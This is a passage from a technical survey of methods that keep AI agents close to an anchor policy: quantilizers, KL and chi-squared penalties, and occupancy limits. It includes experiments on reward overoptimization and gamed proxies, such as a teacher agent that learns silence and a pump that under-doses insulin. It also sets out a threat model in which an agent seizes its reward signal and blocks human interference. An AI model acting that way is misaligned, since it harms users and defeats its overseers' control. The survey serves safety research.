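The user states a tolerated risk, such as breaking a rule 20% of the time. The method takes records of what happened under the safe policy and gives more weight to actions that the combined policy would take more often, which produces an estimate of its risk. It adds an allowance for the next case turning out as badly as possible. Starting from small values of β, it tries larger ones until the estimate exceeds the tolerated risk, then uses the last value that passed. Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most

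α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where α is the tolerated risk, B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen β would change if one record were replaced. The proof requires exact weights, which take too long to compute, so in practice the method approximates them.

Because of the scaling step, an output's final probability can be more than β times its probability under the safe policy. Suppose the new policy chooses output C 99% of the time and A and B 0.5% each, while the safe policy chooses C 2% of the time and A and B 49% each. With β = 2, the method cuts C to 4% and leaves A and B at 0.5%. Scaling then raises C to 80%, forty times its probability under the safe policy. A 0.5-quantilizer would have kept C at 4%. The method's protection comes from the risk estimate, which would reject this value of β if C had been harmful often enough in the records.

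In one experiment, Prinster and colleagues trained a small language model to improve strings of symbols that resembled protein sequences. Some strings broke the rules of the task, and without a limit on rule-breaking, over 80% of the model's outputs soon did. The method kept the rate near the chosen limit while the model continued to improve. With moderate limits, the model did slightly better than with none, probably because it wasted fewer attempts on unusable strings. The method also kept to a 20% limit when an algorithm was choosing which data to learn from, and in some cases it reduced the algorithm's prediction errors.

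The guarantee covers the average over many cases, so the agent may still be unsafe in a particular one. It also assumes that the agent keeps meeting the same kinds of situation. Rare disasters are a greater difficulty, because the allowance for the next case means that certifying a one-in-a-million risk of the worst possible loss would take about a million records of safe behaviour. Taylor's bound needs no such records and covers harms nobody has thought to measure, but it limits them only relative to how often people cause them.

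Designers may also have several models without knowing which is safe. For this case, *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, 2025) proposes comparing the probabilities that the models give to the same output. With two models, the method's rate of unsafe outputs is at most some multiple of the safer model's rate. The models must have enough outputs in common, and the method may decline to answer when they have none.

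## KL-regularized policies: paying for each departure from the anchor

A quantilizer puts a hard cap on the probability of every action. Developers of language models usually set a softer limit, which charges the agent for its average departure from the anchor. The agent chooses the policy π that maximizes

E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖γ),

where E_π[r] is its average proxy reward, γ is the anchor and β is the price of each nat of divergence. An action that people rarely take is expensive under this rule, but the agent will still take it if the reward is high enough.

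### The best policy under a KL penalty

The policy that maximizes this objective is

π*(a) = γ(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Putting π* into the definition of KL divergence gives, for any policy π,

KL(π‖π*) = KL(π‖γ) − E_π[r]/β + ln Z.

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

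E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖γ) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

The left-hand side is the agent's objective. Only the last term on the right depends on π. That term is zero when π = π*, and any other policy scores lower.

If the anchor gives every action the same probability, KL-regularized policies are the ones MacDermott and colleagues use to measure goal-directedness, with 1/β in place of their β. A smaller penalty on divergence therefore means a more goal-directed agent.

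Suppose people take a common action 90% of the time, an uncommon one 9.99% of the time and a rare one 0.01% of the time, with proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 10 respectively.

| Action | Anchor | Proxy reward | KL penalty, β = 2 | KL penalty, β = 1 | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 0 | 83% | 27% | 0% |
| Uncommon | 9.99% | 1 | 15% | 8% | 99% |
| Rare | 0.01% | 10 | 1.4% | 65% | 1% |

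Halving β from 2 to 1 makes the rare action 47 times as likely, and at β = 0.5 the agent would take it more than 99.9% of the time. The quantilizer gets an average proxy reward of 1.09, while the KL-regularized agent at β = 2 gets only 0.29. To match the quantilizer's reward, the KL-regularized agent would need a β of about 1.4, at which it would take the rare action about 9% of the time.

The two agents also respond differently to errors in the proxy. A quantilizer uses only the proxy's ranking of the actions, so it would still take the rare action 1% of the time if the proxy mistakenly scored it 20 instead of 10. At β = 2, the same mistake would raise the KL-regularized agent's probability of taking it from 1.4% to 67%.

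Designers can reduce this sensitivity by capping the reward. Under a KL penalty, no action can become more than exp((r_max − r̄)/β) times as likely as under the anchor, where r_max is the highest possible reward and r̄ is the anchor's average. If they cap rewards at 1 in this example, the rare action stays at about 0.02% even at β = 1. But if the score of 10 was correct, the agent will almost never take a very good action.

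### Reading the solution as a Bayesian update

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how strongly the evidence supports that possibility, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here the anchor is the prior and exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence.

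In the example, the common action starts out 9,000 times as likely as the rare one. At a penalty strength of β = 1, the rare action's reward advantage of 10 counts as evidence of about 22,000 to 1 in its favor, making it 2.4 times as likely as the common action. At β = 2, the same advantage counts as evidence of only 148 to 1, so the common action remains about 61 times as likely as the rare one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that a strong penalty produces a modest update, while a very weak penalty produces one close to accepting the reward as absolute truth.

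The Bayesian reading shows that an agent loses variety without a KL penalty. A language model that only maximizes reward should eventually produce the single highest-scoring text every time. Korbak and colleagues note that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Researchers have seen milder versions of this collapse in translation, summarization and dialogue, where optimized models wrote less fluent and more repetitive text. With the penalty, the target keeps much of the anchor's variety.

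It also separates choosing a bad target from failing to reach a good one. Dymetman analyses the second failure for tasks where a checker marks each answer right or wrong. As β falls towards zero, the target becomes the anchor restricted to right answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged. A real network often cannot represent that target exactly, and at very low β the best available policy is then the one that is right most often. In Dymetman's example, once β is low enough, a policy that is right 98% of the time but gives one answer 88% of the time scores higher than one that is right 93% of the time and nearly preserves the anchor's mixture.

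*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for an agent's whole sequence of steps, so designers can apply the penalty to complete plans as well as to single replies. But Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view gives little help in choosing β. This view also doesn't make the evidence reliable. An error in the proxy acts as false evidence, and lowering β gives that evidence more weight.

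### What a KL budget guarantees

Suppose that designers cap the agent's KL divergence from the anchor at 1 nat instead of penalizing it, and that the anchor would cause some disaster once in a million times. If the agent uses all of its allowed divergence to make the disaster more likely, it can cause the disaster about 9.5% of the time. A quantilizer with the same divergence has a q of about 0.37 and can cause the disaster at most 2.7 times in a million.

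The difference arises because KL divergence is an average of logarithms. Raising an event's probability from ε to p adds roughly p · ln(p/ε) nats to the divergence, so making the event much rarer under the anchor increases the divergence only slightly. If people would cause the disaster one time in a billion, a limit of 1 nat on the divergence still allows a probability of 5.9%, while the quantilizer's limit falls a thousandfold, to 2.7 in a billion.

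A KL budget does give some protection against average harm. Wang and colleagues use a standard inequality to limit how much the proxy's errors can matter. If h(a) is the size of the error for action a, then for every positive number λ,

E_π[h] ≤ ( KL(π‖γ) + ln E_γ[exp(λ · h)] ) / λ.

The last term depends only on the anchor. If large errors are exponentially rare among the anchor's actions, that term stays small, and a KL limit keeps the agent's average error small too. If large errors are more common than that, the term can be huge or infinite, and the inequality then gives no useful bound on the agent's average error.

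Best-of-n sampling fits on the same scale. Its divergence from the anchor is at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The limit is 1.4 nats for the best of ten draws and 10 nats for the best of 60,000. The divergence equals this limit when no two draws can tie and is smaller otherwise. In the earlier example with outputs A, B and C, taking the best of five draws gives a divergence of 0.58 nats from the anchor, below the limit of 0.81.

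The table compares three agents at 1.4 nats. The average utilities apply when utility is standard normal under the anchor. The last column gives the worst case for any utility function.

| Agent | Average utility | Highest possible chance of a one-in-a-million event |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer with a KL budget | 1.67 | 13% |
| Best of ten | 1.54 | 10 in a million |
| Quantilizer, q ≈ 0.25 | 1.28 | 4 in a million |

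The KL-limited agent gets the most utility for a given divergence, but its lead over best-of-ten is small. The event would have a 13% chance only if its reward were far above everything else. If utility is normal and the event consists of the top-scoring millionth of actions, the KL-limited agent causes it about once in a thousand times, which is still a thousand times as often as people would. If the main concern is a rare disaster, best-of-n seems better at modest divergences, but at larger ones it needs an impractical number of draws for every answer.

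### Why the direction of the divergence matters

A KL penalty normally measures KL(agent‖anchor), which is infinite if the agent ever does something people never do. The reverse, KL(anchor‖agent), averages over what people do. Suppose that 10% of the time the agent takes an action no person would take, and otherwise it copies people. KL(anchor‖agent) is then only 0.11 nats, because the agent still does everything people do 90% as often as they do.

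Imitation training keeps this second kind of divergence, KL(human‖imitator), small. It penalizes an imitator heavily for leaving out human behaviour but only slightly for adding other behaviour. Cohen and colleagues show that this can matter a great deal when the imitator is the anchor. If people never take some action and the imitator takes it very occasionally, KL(human‖imitator) is tiny. An agent that copies the imitator exactly then has zero divergence from its anchor but infinite divergence from the human.

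Limiting other measures of distance can give even less protection. The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues prove that when an agent maximizes utility within a limit on this distance, only optimal actions become more likely. Adding 10 percentage points to an action's probability uses 0.1 of the limit, however unlikely the action was before, so the agent moves as much probability as it can onto the action with the highest score. In the three-action example, a limit of 0.1 would let the rare action rise from 0.01% to 10.01%. Even if the anchor were a perfect copy of a trustworthy person, the limit would allow the same increase for an action that person never takes, whereas any finite KL limit would rule that action out.

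Because divergence accumulates, Cohen and colleagues also advise developers to measure it over a whole conversation instead of per token. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a thousand tokens. With that much divergence, a policy could be certain to cause an event that the anchor would cause in only one of 22,000 conversations.

### How quality rises and falls with divergence

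In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quality changes as an agent moves away from its anchor, in this case a language model trained on human demonstrations. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on the labels. They then optimized the language model against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n, and measured its divergence from the anchor.

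The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy, the gold reward closely followed

d(a − b · d) for best-of-n, and d(a − b · ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Under the best-of-n formula, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b, at four times the peak's divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold rewards. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

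Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare how strongly different methods have optimized. Some changes to a policy increase its divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter its behaviour, so a KL budget that is safe for one training method may be too loose for another.

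At any given divergence from the anchor, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, so its effect was much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, a penalty helps by keeping the agent from moving too far from the anchor, and developers who can tell when to stop training may gain little from it.

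Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning fits these methods too. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, although a quadratic in d, the square root of that divergence, did about as well.

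### How large a budget the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule linking the curve to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. They assume that true quality is normally distributed under the anchor, with standard deviation σ. The inequality for average error also works for average gain, and it shows that an agent with a budget of K nats gains at most

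K/λ + λσ²/2

for every positive λ. The best choice of λ turns this into σ√(2K), or 1.4 standard deviations for 1 nat and 4.5 for 10 nats. The same argument applies to losses, so under this assumption K nats can lower true quality by at most σ√(2K).

The amount of comparison data also limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and in this model the agent has no information about the quality of any others. The best of 2M answers should be at most about σ√(2 ln 2M) above average, and only some of those answers will be relevant to a new question. The possible gain therefore grows with the square root of K or of ln M, whichever is smaller. Once K exceeds roughly ln M, the agent can move further from the anchor but has no more reliable information to guide it.

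Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. It implies that ten times as much data increases the useful budget by only about 2.3 nats.

In other experiments from 2026, Wang and colleagues found peaks at much larger divergences when they trained a small language model with two common reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, and no KL penalty. With PPO, the gold reward peaked 1.20 points above its starting value at 27 nats, when the proxy reward had risen by 2.35. With GRPO, it peaked at 1.27, at 39 nats. The result clearly depended on how the policy diverged as well as how far, since methods that changed the reward performed very differently at nearly the same divergence. One that guarded against the proxy's worst possible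 errors reached only 0.79 at 33 nats, while another that guarded against falling far behind the best alternative policy reached 1.43 at 32 nats.

A weak penalty may not prevent quality from collapsing. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models to summarize posts with a penalty of β = 0.01. The gold reward peaked near 100 nats and then fell, although the proxy reward kept rising. The proxy's accuracy on the model's new answers dropped towards chance (50%). When Ono and colleagues gave less weight to answers the proxy might easily have misjudged, the model's summaries beat human-written ones 60% of the time, compared with 21% under ordinary training. At β = 0.001, quality collapsed with either method, so the reweighting did not replace the penalty.

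The divergences that gave the best average quality in these experiments are far too large to guarantee anything about rare disasters. At 27 nats, an agent could cause in every reply an event that its anchor would cause once in 500 billion replies. Much of the measured divergence probably came from harmless changes in style and wording, but a limit on total divergence restricts harmless and dangerous changes alike.

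### When the anchor is overconfident

A KL penalty can also be too strict where the anchor is least reliable. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied simulated robots anchored to a neural network trained on expert demonstrations. In each situation, the network predicted an average action and a standard deviation around it. In situations unlike the demonstrations, the standard deviation shrank almost to zero, when it should have grown because the network had been trained on little similar data. The penalty for departing from the average action was therefore very large in those situations.

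The penalty then becomes enormous. If the agent's actions have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the anchor's have μ₀ and σ₀, the divergence is

ln(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²) / (2σ₀²) − 1/2.

Suppose the agent's mean and the anchor's mean differ by 0.5 and both standard deviations are 0.1. The divergence is 12.5 nats. If the anchor's standard deviation shrinks to 0.01, the divergence rises to about 1,300 nats. The agent then has to match the anchor's mean almost exactly, even if that mean is a poor choice, and training becomes unstable because the updates grow with the penalty.

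Rudner and colleagues confirmed that the anchor's false confidence caused the problem by keeping its average actions fixed and changing only its standard deviations. In a task where a simulated hand had to open a door, the anchor's average actions succeeded about 80% of the time. With standard deviations from ordinary neural-network methods, the trained agent succeeded at most 20% of the time and later got worse. With standard deviations from a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data, the agent succeeded nearly every time. Setting a minimum standard deviation did not solve the problem, because the anchor's standard deviation still did not grow in unfamiliar situations.

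The remedy, an anchor that represents its uncertainty, lets the agent explore more freely in unfamiliar situations. This helped the robots learn, but it is a drawback for safety because designers have the least evidence about what a person would do in those situations.

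## Two ways the anchor fails to hold

A KL limit depends on two assumptions. Large errors in the proxy reward must be extremely rare among the anchor's actions, and the anchor must give almost no probability to things people would never do. If either assumption is false, an agent can stay close to its anchor in KL divergence and still waste all its optimization on those errors, or do something no person would do.

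### When large errors are not rare enough

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy reward as true utility plus an error, and ask how quickly large values become rare under the anchor. As x grows, the chance of exceeding x falls at least exponentially in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, but more slowly than any exponential in a heavy-tailed one. Financial returns are an example of heavy tails, since a single day's crash can outweigh years of ordinary trading.

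If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the anchor, some policies can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the anchor. If true utility is light-tailed, its average under these policies stays close to its average under the anchor. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart because a huge increase in proxy reward brings no real improvement.

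To prove it, they choose a high threshold t and change the anchor's behaviour in only one way, by making rewards above t occur with total probability c/t. Each of those rewards is worth more than t, so together they add at least about c to the average. The divergence is at most about

(c/t) · ln( 1 / F(t) ),

where F(t) is the anchor's own chance of exceeding t. With heavy tails, ln(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t. Raising the threshold therefore shrinks the divergence towards zero, while the gain stays at c or more.

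For example, let the anchor's chance of an error above x be 1/x³ for every x above 1. The agent can then gain more by departing less:

| Threshold | Anchor's chance of exceeding it | Agent's chance | Rise in average proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 nats |
| 1 million | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 10,000 | 150 | 0.003 nats |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10²⁷ | 1 in a million | 1,500 | 0.00005 nats |

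In the last row, the agent acts as the anchor would 999,999 times in a million, so its true utility hardly changes unless the one remaining action is a disaster. If the error were light-tailed, with a probability e⁻ˣ of exceeding x, raising its average by 15 would take at least 12.2 nats.

The same construction works for a language model. Its reward depends only on the finished text, and it can produce any distribution of finished texts through its choice of tokens.

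Quantilizers are vulnerable too. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that picks at random among the anchor's actions that score above some threshold, as a quantilizer does. Suppose that true utility is standard normal under the anchor, but that one action in 10,000, regardless of quality, receives 100 extra points by mistake. A 0.01-quantilizer averages a true utility of 2.64, and a 0.001-quantilizer averages 3.06. A 0.0001-quantilizer picks only the mistaken actions and averages 0. The ratio bound still limits the harm it can do, but it does no better on average than the anchor. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in the limit as the threshold rises, average true utility falls back to the anchor's average whenever the error is independent of utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail.

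Their results for light tails are more encouraging. If utility and error are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then the true utility of the best policy grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. But independence is a strong condition. Suppose the proxy makes sizeable errors on mediocre answers and none on very good or very bad ones. Even if its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, the highest scores will go mostly to mediocre answers that the proxy overrates, and true utility will no longer grow without limit.

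### Tests on real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a smaller one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. Both models scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The smaller model's scores were close to a normal distribution, as were Starling's scores for the chatbot's texts. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for the random strings were heavy-tailed.

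Sampling seldom finds extreme cases, so they also used a search method designed to find text that fools models. The highest-scoring text it found scored 2.24 on Starling, but the chatbot would have produced it with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. An agent that gave this text as its answer 1% of the time would diverge from the chatbot by 13 nats and raise its average reward by less than 0.03. For these models, the tested errors were too small and too improbable to cause catastrophic Goodhart.

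The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and a light-tailed reward suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed. The finding also doesn't explain why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall under optimization, since independent light-tailed errors should not cause that. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that errors and quality are not independent, because the features that a reward model overrates also make an answer worse.

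The theorems also don't predict that training will find the useless policies, which are only one family among many with high proxy rewards. With a fixed penalty per nat of KL divergence, reward and divergence may both keep growing, and true utility may grow with them. Kwa and colleagues are more worried about a fixed limit on total KL divergence. An agent that already exploits an error occasionally can gain more by making those rare exploits more extreme, and it can stay within the limit by letting its ordinary answers get worse.

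A cap on the reward rules out heavy tails, but the real stakes may be heavy-tailed too. For example, a trading agent with a capped reward has no reason to treat a ruinous day as worse than a bad one.

### What a careful imitator cannot rule out

The other assumption is that the anchor can stand in for a trusted person. Designers would like to measure how far the agent departs from what that person would do, but they have only a model that has learned to predict the person. Cohen and colleagues show that even an ideal predictor would be a poor substitute in new situations.

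Their ideal predictor considers every computer program that might have produced the person's recorded actions. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of its length, then gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts those actions. The predictor then averages the programs' predictions by weight. No real computer could run this method, known as Solomonoff induction, but it is a standard model of careful, open-minded reasoning.

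Now take any utility function U and any event E that has never happened. Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 1 concerns what the agent can do once E occurs. There is then a policy that gets as close as one likes to the highest achievable utility, judged by the predictor's own model of the world. The policy's total divergence from the imitator, over all its remaining actions, is at most

K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ) + d bits,

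where one bit is 0.69 nats. K(U) and K(E) are the lengths of the shortest programs that compute the utility function and recognise the event. K(v · ξ) is the length of a program for one number, the target utility v multiplied by the probability ξ that the predictor gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for searching through possible plans. The bound does not depend on how many actions remain or on how trustworthy the person was.

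The proof pairs each program that predicts the person with a second version that has an added instruction: once E has happened, stop acting like the person and pursue U as effectively as possible. The added code has the length given above. Since E has never happened, the two versions have made exactly the same predictions, so past data cannot favour either one. The second version's weight therefore stays smaller than the first's by a factor of 2 for every added bit. This is true for every program, so the imitator must give at least this fraction of its probability to a sudden switch to optimizing U. An agent that makes the switch is penalized for its improbability once, and nothing it does afterwards adds to the penalty.

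This is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's case for the safety of pure imitators. They argued that a rule with exceptions is more complicated than acting like a human throughout, and such a rule does get less weight here. Suppose the added code takes 1,000 bits. A pure imitator would switch with probability about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively never. But an optimizer anchored to that imitator can switch with certainty by using 693 nats. If its designers allow an average of 0.001 nats per token, a lifetime of 700,000 tokens is enough. Even a lifetime budget of 10 nats would let it switch with probability about 1.5%.

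More data helps surprisingly little. As the records grow, more of the simple events have already happened, so the agent must wait for a more complicated one. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous training datasets.

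The theorem is about high utility, and predicting catastrophe from it requires further assumptions. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent whose utility is the sum of its future rewards, which a very short program can describe. The policy in the theorem is dangerous if the only way to guarantee nearly maximal reward is to seize control of the reward signal and stop people from interfering, and if the agent is clever enough to see this. If the best plans for a task are harmless, the theorem gives no reason for alarm.

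### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested whether a real language model has similar weaknesses as an anchor by training an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, served as the anchor and also played the student. Another model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

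The researchers first tried an ordinary KL penalty but found no setting that worked. A weak penalty became irrelevant once the agent found a high-scoring strategy, and a strong one stopped it from learning at all. They therefore built a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty message from the teacher led to an empty reply from the student, which the scoring model rated as neutral and rewarded with 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral also predicted silence, so staying silent used very little more of it. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation and earned more rewards. With 10 nats, it could not guarantee silence, but it used almost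 its whole budget trying to stay silent and had moderate success.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations. The more an agent had optimized, the less often its teaching won:

| Comparison | First teacher judged better | First teacher judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

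Ten nats are enough to make a one-in-22,000 event certain, but Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a remark such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from real human conversation than from Mixtral, and the budget allowed more departure from human behavior than its size suggested. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agent sent empty messages about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat agent sent them more often, although the divergence per token was smaller.

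The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows an optimizer turning a small initial departure into a lasting, simple pattern unlike human behavior. But the proof relies on a short program for maximizing reward, and the agent did not reach silence through one. Silence is simple in its own right. Language models also tend to continue patterns that have already repeated several times, which may be enough to explain why staying silent used so little of the budget. Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian predictor, the judge was another language model, and a teacher being rude is much less serious than a catastrophe. Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show the failure they predict.

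### An imitator that asks for help

Their proposed solution is an anchor that never overestimates how likely a person is to take an action. It comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which describes an imitator that keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose one model of a driver predicts braking 90% of the time and swerving 10%, while another predicts 70% and 30%. The imitator brakes 70% of the time and swerves 10%. The remaining 20% of the time, it asks the driver what to do.

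When the true description of the person is among the plausible models, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. An agent therefore diverges from the imitator at least as much as from the person, so a budget measured from the imitator is at least as strict as one measured from the person. If the person would never take some action, the agent cannot take it either. One plausible model that rules out an action is enough to give it zero probability, so an optimizer can no longer amplify simple but unhuman behaviour.

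The guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ if the imitator keeps every model whose weight exceeds a threshold, which must be below δ times the initial weight of the true description. Describing a person takes a very long program, so the threshold is tiny and the imitator has to keep a vast number of models. The more their predictions differ, the more often it asks. Cohen and colleagues report that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, over all time, is finite, so requests must become rarer but need not stop. For example, if the probability fell as 1/√t, it would be 0.1% at the millionth step, and the imitator would have asked about 2,000 times by then.

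Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. A few separately trained models might approximate the plausible set, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the set could omit the one model that matters. They also accept that an agent held this close to human behaviour may be only moderately better than people.

### Penalties that grow faster

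Both failures exploit the fact that KL divergence charges little for making a very rare action much more common. The chi-squared divergence,

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ P(x)² / Q(x) − 1,

charges far more. Raising a one-in-a-million action to one in a hundred uses 0.08 nats of KL divergence but gives a chi-squared divergence of about 100. The three strategies in the table of heavy-tailed errors have chi-squared divergences of roughly 10⁵, 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵. If the errors have a standard deviation of σ under the anchor, an agent's average error can exceed the anchor's by at most σ√χ², however heavy the tail.

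In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) place these measures on one scale, the Rényi divergences, which vary by order. Order 1 is KL divergence, order 2 is ln(1 + χ²), and infinite order is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities, so limiting it bounds that ratio. They prove that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, limiting a higher-order Rényi divergence keeps the average reward finite where limiting KL does not. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks that inflated the reward of particular tokens, higher orders also kept the proxy closer to a gold reward model than KL did.

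The choice of penalty matters even when rewards are bounded. Under a KL penalty of strength β, an action's probability can grow by a factor of up to about exp(R/β), where R is the range of the reward. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) shows that adding a chi-squared penalty of the same strength lowers this limit to roughly 1 + R/β. With R = 10 and β = 1, the limit falls from about 22,000 to about 11.

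They illustrate the difference with a reward model that has too little data. Suppose the anchor takes a safe action, worth 0.5, half the time. It takes each of two other actions 0.5% of the time. One is worth 1 and the other 0, but neither appears in the data, and the reward model happens to confuse them. At β = 0.1, an agent with a KL penalty takes the worthless action 60% of the time and the safe one 40%. With the chi-squared penalty added, it takes the worthless action 3% of the time and the safe one 93%. With a KL penalty alone, the agent takes the safe action at most 83% of the time, however strong the penalty is.

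Huang and colleagues use this to derive a training method for language models that changes one line of DPO, a common algorithm. They prove that the trained model does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover adequately. The proof assumes that human comparisons follow a known statistical rule based on the true reward, so it applies to mistakes caused by scarce data but not to faults that all the raters overlook. It also requires a model flexible enough to represent the best policy, and designers have to choose β without knowing its ideal value.

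In practice the improvement in average quality has been small. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025), the chi-squared method's summaries of posts beat human-written ones 39.2% of the time, compared with 38.8% for DPO and 40.2% for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The method's theoretical advantage is greatest for rare, extreme actions, and comparing ordinary summaries hardly tests those.

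### Limiting where the agent goes

Keeping each action close to the anchor's can also fail to prevent harm that builds up over many steps. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a simulated insulin pump whose proxy reward puts too much weight on saving money. The pump learned to give slightly less insulin than the anchor at each step. Its actions stayed close to the anchor's, but the patient's blood sugar went far outside the healthy range.

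They therefore limit the agent's occupancy measure, the share of time it spends in each state taking each action. This resembles Kosoy's quantilal control, but Laidlaw and colleagues penalize the chi-squared divergence between the agent's shares and the anchor's instead of the largest ratio. If the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under the anchor, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ],

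with each gain in standard deviations of that reward under the anchor. For a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If the agent needs a divergence of 4 for the same proxy gain, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer guarantees any improvement. They also show that almost no limit on actions alone can give a guarantee of this kind.

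Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in several simulations. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and an unrestricted agent raised it by blocking the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway could move freely. The table gives median true rewards (higher is better), with traffic and blood sugar in thousands.

| Training method | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Blood sugar | Watering tomatoes |
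|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor, no further training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy with no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

In the blood sugar task, nearly all the improvement came from limiting occupancy instead of actions. A KL penalty on occupancy reached −48.9, while a chi-squared penalty on actions reached only −74.8. In the tomato task, the agent needed both changes, limiting occupancy instead of actions and using chi-squared instead of KL.

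These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, which designers could not identify without knowing the true reward, but the chi-squared penalties worked over a wider range of strengths. Nobody can calculate an occupancy measure exactly in a large environment, so the method trains a second network to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the anchor's, and the quality of the penalty depends on how accurate that network is. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, limiting occupancy is the same as limiting actions. In that setting, Laidlaw and colleagues measured a true reward of 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the anchor. The difference between limiting occupancy and limiting actions will matter more for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

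### Correcting the reward instead

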